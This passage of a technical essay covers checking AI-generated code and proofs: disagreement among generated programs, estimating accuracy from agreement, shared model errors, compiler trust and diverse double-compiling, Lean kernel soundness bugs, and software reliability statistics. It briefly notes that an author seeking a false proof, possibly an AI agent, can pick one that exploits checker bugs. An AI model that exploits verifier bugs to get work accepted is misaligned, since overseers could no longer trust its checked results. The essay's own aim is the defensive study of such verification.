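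Incoherence also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the reference programs. When Valentin and colleagues ranked them by the share of tasks with any disagreement and by the share with any error, the rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace reference programs for comparing models. That seems too strong, because ranking the same models by their published average disagreement and error rates gives a correlation of about 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. Llama 4 Maverick had the third-lowest disagreement rate on MBPP but the eleventh-lowest error rate, so a model that repeats its mistakes can look better than it is.

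Tambon and Papadakis object that the method needs many programs and assumes that incorrect ones differ. The lower bound holds however the errors are distributed, but the second objection does apply to treating agreement as a sign of correctness. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement across several models instead of one, which tracked correctness better on LiveCodeBench. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) also takes into account how far the programs' behaviours differ. Neither change can reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

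### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have long tried to learn more from agreement than a lower bound. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method estimates the answers from the current error rates, updates the error rates from those answers, and repeats until the estimates converge. It assumes that the observers' errors are independent given the true answer.

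With three sources that give yes-or-no verdicts, a short formula can replace the repeated guessing, as Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Fast and Three-rious*. Suppose that each source judges whether programs are correct, and that its errors are balanced, meaning that it accepts wrong programs as often as it rejects correct ones. Two sources with accuracies α and β agree when both are right or both are wrong:

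agreement rate = αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)

Let a = 2α − 1 and b = 2β − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The equation then becomes:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = ab

Suppose that sources A and B agree on 74% of programs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. This gives ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a = 0.8, and then b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. The three accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and we found them without knowing whether any of the programs was correct.

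The same agreement rates would also fit accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so we must assume that the sources are better than chance. If the errors aren't balanced, there are seven unknowns: the share of correct programs and two error rates for each source. Three verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. So three sources are just enough for an estimate, but Torrance (1994) points out in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* that testing the model's fit takes at least four.

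### How a shared error misleads the estimate

Suppose that B and C share some errors, so that both are wrong on 12% of programs, while their accuracies stay at 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6%. The increase corresponds to an error correlation of 0.33, well within the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models. B and C are then also both right more often, so their agreement rate rises from 62% to 74%. A's errors remain independent of theirs, so the other two agreement rates don't change.

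| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A, the most accurate source, now looks no better than the least accurate one, because B and C agree with each other and A disagrees with both. Multiplying the estimated error rates of B and C gives an estimate that both are wrong on 1.6% of programs, but the true figure is 12%.

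Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this. If half of the programs are correct, three independent sources with the accuracies in the last column would produce every pattern of verdicts exactly as often as the real sources do.

Shared errors can sometimes be detected because the formula gives an impossible answer. If B and C were both wrong on 18% of programs, the formula would give B an accuracy of about 102%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a subtler sign. Accuracy on a finite set of items is a ratio of whole numbers, so a solution that contains an unresolved square root can't be right. In the example above, a is √0.32, which is such a solution. But in a finite sample, even independent sources will match by chance a little more or less often than expected, so this test probably gives too many false alarms to show how much error the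 sources share.

Medical researchers know this bias well, because diagnostic tests that work in similar ways tend to fail on the same patients. In Torrance's simulations, the method usually underestimated the error rates of dependent observers and overestimated those of independent ones. We could add a term for the dependence, but Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones are dependent.

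Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence between language models that act as judges. Their approach outperformed the standard methods on three real datasets. They also prove that a method that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges it uses, even if every judge is better than chance, because it counts judges that are wrong together as overwhelming evidence. Modelling the dependence better requires some idea of its structure, and a developer seldom knows in advance which artifacts share a misreading.

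### Counting shared contradictions

Logical contradictions reveal errors without assuming independence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that if classifiers place an item in two mutually exclusive classes, at least one classifier must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to errors that two models share.

Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. In one pair, the claims are that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Each model judges the two claims separately. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement. They call this bound the "consistency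 floor".

For example, suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, a mistake the paper calls a "flip". If both models flip, their answers are consistent and agree with each other, just as they would if both were right.

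On four datasets, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' text answers, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" and so accepted both claims more often. After the experimenters adjusted for this, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. With the same adjustment, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted on the three harder datasets were false, and the floor could certify 2% to 11%.

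Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations. With probes, the floor accounted for 5% to 77% of false agreement. In the 5% case, both probes had flipped in 73% of the shared errors. The experimenters had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. Greater consistency can therefore lower the floor without reducing shared errors.

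This limitation is serious for checking code, which the study did not test. A developer could ask two models whether a program meets its description and, separately, whether it violates it. But suppose both models think the largest element of [-5, -2, -10] should be 0. They will accept a program that returns 0 and deny that it violates the description, so there is no contradiction to count. Shared misreadings of a description are probably often consistent like this. An ambiguous description could also make it defensible to say both that the program meets it and that the program violates it, so accepting both claims wouldn't prove an error.

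### Models from different families

Since the floor misses so much, a developer might try to prevent shared errors by pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on the same four datasets and a fifth, using the correct answers to count the shared errors. They used mass-mean probes, which compare a claim with the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which fit a standard statistical classifier to the activations.

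| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation fell with both kinds of probe, but false agreement hardly changed. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of it, so the drop in correlation reduced false agreement by only about one percentage point.

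Part of the comparison was unfair to mixed pairs. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out made the error rates about equal. Correlation remained lower across families, but false agreement still fell by no more than about one percentage point.

False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation could even lead to more false agreement if its models were weaker. On a dataset of simple factual statements, that pair had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. Mixing models may be more useful for programs, as it was in the voting experiments of Nogueira and colleagues, because two wrong programs can still give different outputs. In either case, a developer needs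 some known answers to find out which pair is best.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

Suppose again that two models judge 100 pairs of claims. They have two accepted claims in common in 6 pairs, one in 80 and none in 14. The 6 pairs certainly contain shared errors and the 14 contain none. In the other 80, the claim that both models accept may be true or false. Swapping which claim was true would turn a shared correct answer into a shared error without changing the models' answers.

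False agreement could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are possible without assuming something about which claims are true. For the models' text answers, the median upper limit ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets, while actual false agreement ranged from 2% to 33%.

Assuming that models err independently gives a tighter but unreliable limit on shared errors. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so Gorbett and colleagues estimated each model's error rate with Dawid and Skene's method and used the lower rate in each pair as a ceiling. The ceiling was often too low because the method counted shared errors as evidence of accuracy. The actual rate of shared errors exceeded it for 51 of 78 pairs of models on claims about film reviews, and for 39 of 105 on claims about whether one text implies another.

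Programs can also agree and still be wrong. Valentin and colleagues show how many comparisons it takes to conclude that disagreement is rare. If 299 comparisons, each with two new programs and a new input, reveal no difference, the disagreement rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The error rate could still be anything from zero to 100%, because a model that always makes the same mistake would also produce no differences.

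Reviewers can decide which agreed answers to check first even without an upper bound. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. About 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. The ranking requires no correct answers for the claims under review, but training the probes requires some labelled claims.

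To estimate how many shared errors remain, someone has to find the correct answers for a random sample of the cases where the artifacts agree. A developer who investigates only the disagreements will never see an error that all the artifacts share.

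## What must still be trusted?

Someone who looks up the right answers for a sample of cases still relies on the tools that ran the programs and compared the outputs. These tools are part of the trusted base, the components whose failure would invalidate every check. The description is also part of the trusted base, because the program, tests and specification all derive from it.

| Component | What a fault could do | How to cross-check it |
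|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Report a failed or skipped test as passed | Run the tests on a program known to be wrong |
| Compiler | Produce a program that behaves differently from its source code | Build with an unrelated compiler and compare |
| Equivalence check | Treat two different programs or specifications as the same | Ask a second solver |
| Proof checker | Accept a proof of a false statement | Use separately written checkers |
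| Description | Lead every artifact to the same unwanted behaviour | Ask the people who need the program |

A broken test runner is the easiest of these to notice. A function that finds the largest element of a list but starts its maximum at 0 should fail a test that expects −2 for [-5, -2, -10]. If the runner reports a pass, the developer knows not to trust its other results.

A test runs the compiled program, so it can expose a compiler fault that affects the test's input. A proof is usually about the source code and assumes that the compiler and its supporting code preserve the meaning. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. More than 105 million runs on altered inputs found no memory errors in the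 verified code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs.

Equivalence checks often rely on a solver, and a second solver can repeat the work. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a system that checks generated artifacts against the user's request. For code, one solver produced 1,528 proofs and another confirmed them all. But both solvers received the same formulas, so a mistake in translating a program into a formula would have affected both. The system therefore compares the translation with the real program on a large set of calls, 1.36 million for one task, and attempts no proof if any result differs. This comparison could still miss a translation error that affects only inputs outside that set.

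### Two compilers, neither trusted alone

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions a computer runs. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, and developers build each new version with an older one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson publicised a weakness in this arrangement. Someone who tampers with a compiler's binary can make it add unwanted code to the programs it builds, including later versions of itself. The compiler's source code stays clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the tampering, and rebuilding the compiler with its own binary doesn't remove it.

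*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), a paper written in 2005 and posted online five years later, develops a check that Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. Let A be the binary in question, s its supposed source code, and T an unrelated compiler. Let c(s, X) be the binary that compiler X produces from s. The check has four steps:

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result, c(s, A), is identical to A. If A can't reproduce itself, the final comparison will probably fail for innocent reasons.
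2. Compile s with T. The result, B = c(s, T), will normally have different bytes from A because T chooses different machine instructions. But if s really is A's source code, B behaves as A does.
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result, c(s, B), with A bit for bit.

Compilers that behave alike produce the same binary from the same source, even if their own instructions are arranged differently. The first step showed that A produces itself from s, so if B behaves like A, c(s, B) will also be A. If A contains code that s doesn't describe, c(s, B) will lack that code and the comparison will fail. A can't interfere, because the second and third steps never run it.

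T can be slow, and it can even contain hidden code, provided that this code doesn't affect the result in the same way as whatever is hidden in A. Two binaries can differ in so many ways that two corrupted ones could hardly match by accident. The remaining risk is deliberate coordination, and nobody can estimate its probability from failure rates. Wheeler recommends making coordination harder by choosing a T from different developers, preferably one older than A, and running it on a different kind of computer. He compares a successful result to legal rather than mathematical proof.

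The check rests on these assumptions:

- **No shared corruption.** T, the comparison program and the computers they run on must not contain hidden code that affects the result in the same way as A's.
- **Deterministic builds.** The same source code and settings must always give the same bytes. A timestamp in the output is enough to break this.
- **The same language.** T must interpret every construct in s as A does.
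- **Matching source.** The tester must have the exact binary that people use and the source code that supposedly produced it. A match says nothing about other copies.

A match also doesn't show that the compiler is correct. If s contains a mistake or malicious code, the binary does too, but someone reading s can now find it.

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger gcc as T. The first comparison failed, and tracing the two causes took considerable effort. One was an error in how tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers, which made a tcc built by tcc choose longer instructions than a tcc built by gcc. The other was a 10-byte number stored in 12 bytes, where the two spare bytes held whatever was already in memory. Neither changed what the compiler did in this trial, though the number error could have produced faulty code for other programs. After Wheeler patched both,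 the binaries matched exactly.

The trial shows that the procedure is workable and strict enough to expose small defects. It is weak evidence that tcc was clean, because Wheeler had also used gcc to build the first tcc in the series, so a corrupted gcc could have affected both sides of the comparison. Wheeler named gcc as a future test case and later wrote his doctoral dissertation on the method, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009).

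### Reproducible builds

Deterministic builds also allow a simpler check, in which independent groups rebuild a published program and see whether their result matches. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same specified environment gets the same bytes. The check would expose tampering on the publisher's build machine.

Debian, a large Linux distribution, has gone furthest in turning reproducible builds from an experiment into policy. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, runs a service that tries to reproduce Debian's official packages. In one of its counts for Debian 13 on ordinary 64-bit PCs, 36,427 packages (96.9%) built reproducibly, 829 gave differing results and 252 failed to build. For the next release, Debian requires packages to be reproducible before they enter "testing", the stage where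 they wait for release, as Borisov (2026) reported in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

If everyone who rebuilds a package uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all reproduce the same corrupted program. Reproducible builds therefore don't replace diverse double-compiling, but they make it easier by removing timestamps and other accidental differences.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

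A formal proof spells out every inference, and the checker only has to confirm that each one follows a rule of the logic. One rule allows us to conclude Q from P and "P implies Q". To check a step that uses this rule, the checker looks for earlier proofs of P and of the implication, and compares the formulas symbol by symbol. How the author found the proof doesn't matter. If a language model writes an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof because the step matches no rule.

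In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for AI. The division lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read, such as Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.

The kernel can have bugs too, so developers also write independent checkers for the same proof language. Metamath, an older language with very few built-in rules, has checkers in several programming languages. Lean's official kernel is in C++, and its main external checker, nanoda, is in Rust. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection for Lean. The hope is the same as in N-version programming, but proof checking suits the approach better because every checker should give the same yes-or-no verdict on a proof, and a single rejection is enough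 to stop a false theorem.

### Faults in proof checkers

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner writes that developers found very few of these bugs in Lean until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. One bug, fixed on 22 July, was found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026).

Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple procedure on whole numbers and has been open for nearly a century. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested data types before checking them. Nanoda did check those parameters, but the old version failed to verify a name in another kind of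 expression. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a parameter that the kernel didn't check.

Ordinary proofs may almost never trigger both bugs, but an author looking for a false proof can choose one that does. The checkers' failure rates on ordinary proofs are therefore little evidence of their safety against such an author. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, because its developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's.

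A third checker, lean4lean, is a separate program written in a different language, but it shared the kernel's bug because its developer had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a veteran developer of proof assistants, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this. A security-focused AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came to light through a deliberate search for bugs rather than a published false theorem, but they show that the two programs have different faults.

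Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few basic axioms and derive these types as theorems. That takes more work, but a mistake in a derivation makes a proof fail instead of making the logic unsound.

Lean's developers have kept the larger kernel and begun to verify the checkers themselves. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche needs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that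 the translation follows the same algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way, much as in diverse double-compiling. The argument is somewhat circular because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, but a flaw in that proof would go unnoticed only if it coincided with a bug in the official kernel.

These checkers are already in serious use. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being told to.

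Faults outside the logic of Lean's kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. Lean's newer checking command reduces this risk by exporting the finished proof and rechecking it in a sandbox, separately from most of Lean's other code.

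De Moura acknowledges that the current method for rechecking proofs with external kernels can't handle the largest proofs, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

### What the checked statement means

No number of checkers can establish that a theorem's formal statement matches its English one. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written proofs, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

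Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody will be able to prove it. A misstatement that weakens a theorem is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may still be true and easier to prove. Generated software specifications that are too weak cause the same problem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code might have assumed that the code covered its main result.

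Long definitions make it hard even for experts to compare a formal statement with its English version. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena Project had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The project considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, which is reasonable for a theorem of this form. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. However, a definition so loose that it admitted every group would make the theorem trivial to prove.

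Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a small audit of the site's mathematical claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files behind those claims, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

The proof that people read can also differ from the one that Lean checks. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty written proof into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, is true, but the written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem using the correct factorisation, but the written proof is still wrong.

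Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, the paper's bound requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but it could mislead someone who reuses the paper's lemma, just as a verified program's comments can mislead the next developer.

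### The description

Some defects in a description can be detected before anyone writes a program. Shashank gives the example of an online shop that offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more and also requires that adding items never lowers the amount charged. With a shipping fee of $4.99, a $49.99 order costs $54.98 and a $50 order costs $50, so no program can follow both rules. Shashank's system uses language models to translate each rule into logic, then searches for inputs for which no output satisfies every rule. It found nine of the ten conflicts that Shashank planted in a set of programming tasks.

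Comparing the generated programs would have revealed much less. In nine of the ten tasks, three Claude models resolved the conflict the same way. Every program passed the tests its own model had written, even though the programs contained 33 violations of the intended requirements. Shashank's system still certified three of these violations, all on one task where both formal translations and all three programs interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. Checking another reading of the phrase would have exposed them, but only if someone had thought of that reading.

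The tools can't detect the mistake when a user clearly describes the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks for the largest element of [−5, −2, −10] but needs the value furthest from zero, which is −10. The program returns −2, the tests check for −2, and the proof succeeds. Showing the user this example might reveal the mistake, but [5, 2, 10] would not, because both readings give 10.

The description can also omit something that only the user knows. If a temperature sensor records 999 whenever a reading is missing, the largest-element function will report 999 degrees as the week's highest temperature. That output matches the description, and an independently written program, specification and proof would all confirm it.

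## How strong a reliability claim can several partial checks support?

A certifier deciding whether safety-critical software may go into service usually relies on the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the software fails on an input drawn at random from real use. Knowing only that a program, its tests and its specification agree is little help with that decision. Testing alone can realistically support a figure of about one in 10,000. A proof or a second program can support a stronger claim, but neither can lower the limit set by errors common to all the evidence, such as a wrong specification.

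### Failure-free tests

A program that fails on a fraction p of demands passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is at most 5% and the program has passed every test, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p, so the number of tests needed is:

n ≈ 3 / p

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing feasible down to about one in 10,000. Some aircraft functions must fail less than once in a billion hours, and showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes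 that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

For a function that finds the largest element of an array, a computer can run 30,000 tests almost instantly. Meeting the formula's conditions is harder. One condition is a correct oracle, which a model that shares the program's mistakes can't provide. If the oracle recognises only half of failures, the same tests support a claimed failure rate of at most one in 5,000, instead of one in 10,000.

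Each kind of input must also occur as often in the tests as in real use. A function that starts its maximum at 0 would pass any number of tests on summer temperatures, then fail for every winter week that stays below 0. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to adjust the claim when the frequencies differ, but the tester still has to know how they differ.

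Similar tests support a weaker reliability claim than the same number of independent tests. If 30,000 tests consist of 300 groups of near-copies, and each group passes or fails as a whole, they can support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming that tests are independent can make a claim extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a run of successes.

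Cautious assumptions about the assessor's prior beliefs can also raise the number of tests needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares a standard choice of prior beliefs with a worst-case analysis. When the tests reveal a few failures, the worst-case analysis requires roughly ten times as many tests. Under some prior beliefs, no number of later successes is enough to support the reliability claim after a single failure.

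The formula also applies only to one fixed program. If an agent revises the program after a failure, the count starts again. Generating programs until one passes weakens the claim too, as it does with any set of tests.

### Two legs for one claim

A certifier who doubts the test oracle gains little confidence from more tests with the same oracle. Safety engineers therefore sometimes support one claim with two different lines of evidence, called legs. A British defence standard, for example, suggested logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) began to develop a theory of how much confidence the second leg adds. A later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004), works through several examples.

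Each leg has evidence and assumptions. In the testing leg, a program passes 4,603 tests, which gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests represent real use and are independent. Let ε be the doubt that remains if the assumptions hold, here 1%, and u the probability that they are false. If we conservatively treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are:

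doubt from testing = ε(1 − u) + u

With u also at 1%, the doubt is about 2%. More tests reduce ε, but the total can never fall below u.

In the verification leg, a proof shows that the program meets its formal specification. The main assumption is that the specification captures what the users need. If it does, Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as certain, so the only doubt is the probability v that the assumption is false. For the two legs together:

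doubt ≤ ε · P(only the verification assumption is false) + P(both assumptions are false)

Suppose ε, u and v are all 10%. Testing alone then gives 81% confidence and verification alone gives 90%. The benefit of combining them depends on how often their assumptions are false together:

| Probability that both assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 1%, as under independence | 98.1% |
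| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10%, so they are always false together | 90% |

The first row is one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, and the others follow from the same formula. In the last row the tests add nothing to the proof.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions will be independent in practice. An assessor who discovers that the tests didn't represent real use may reasonably wonder whether the specification misdescribes real use too. The evidence can also link the legs, because a single test failure refutes the other leg's claim that the program is perfect. The testing leg may still hold, because one failure in more than 6,600 tests supports a claimed failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

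### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the same two legs, testing and proof, in more detail. In their model, the specification and the test oracle may each be wrong. They assumed, pessimistically, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program verifies against a wrong specification. A wrong specification also makes an unreliable program more likely in the model. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much doubt remains after about 4,600 failure-free tests and a successful proof.

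In one example, the specification has a 65% chance of being right and the oracle has a 50% chance. The first row below gives Littlewood and Wright's results. The other rows apply their formula to the same example with more overlap between the two errors.

| Probability that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
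| 10% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5%, as under independence | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

So the published reduction of almost two-thirds depends on the two errors overlapping less than they would by chance. In another of their examples, the specification is wrong with probability 20%, and the verifier never accepts a faulty program when the specification is correct. The remaining doubt ranges from 0.02%, if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, to 9.8%, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

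Passing every test can even reduce confidence in a program. In one case, an assessor is 99.6% confident that the program fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and expects about four failures in 10,000. The tests should then reveal about seven failures in 17,921 runs, but they reveal none. The assessor's probability that the oracle is wrong therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because the assessor believes that a wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification, confidence in the program falls to 67%.

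Adding a second leg can also lower confidence. In another case, confidence starts at 80%. A successful proof alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but together they raise it to only 96.7%. The assessor had given the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so the successful proof was surprising, and a wrong specification became a plausible explanation for it.

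Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this last case look unrealistic, and that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate such effects. They take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. But the mechanism is sensible, because a result that looks too good can be evidence against the instrument that produced it. They also warn against trusting such a model's numbers without understanding how they arise.

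### A second channel that may be perfect

The two legs are arguments about one program. Another approach is to run two programs, or channels, side by side, so that either can keep the system safe. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it could plausibly be called faultless. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults. Littlewood had earlier suggested, in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, that logical evidence that a system has no faults could support a probabilistic claim.

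Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. To be conservative, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
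4. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore tells us nothing about whether B is perfect, and we can multiply the two probabilities.

probability that the system fails ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

This bound holds even if some demands are hard for both channels. Such demands rule out multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs, but here they could only change how often an imperfect B fails along with A. The third step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

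A proof of correctness doesn't by itself make B perfect in this sense, so p_B must account for doubts about the specification as well as possible faults in the verifier. If B fails any test, the claim that it is perfect no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must then be replaced.

They consider values of p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for carefully verified software, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, Strigini and Wright see a second use for these probabilities in estimating the chance that a single system will never fail in its lifetime.

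The bound applies only when both channels are running and either can put the system into a safe state. A program and its test suite don't meet this condition, and neither do two programs that developers compared once before release. A drawback of the two-channel design is that either channel can shut the system down when nothing is wrong.

### Doubt about the two numbers

In practice assessors have only beliefs about p_A and p_B, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements, in which case p_A is 0.0005 and p_B is 0.005. If they didn't, both are eleven times as high. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of the product is about 0.000033, more than three times the product of the averages.

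Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that such a fault makes the system fail on every demand:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

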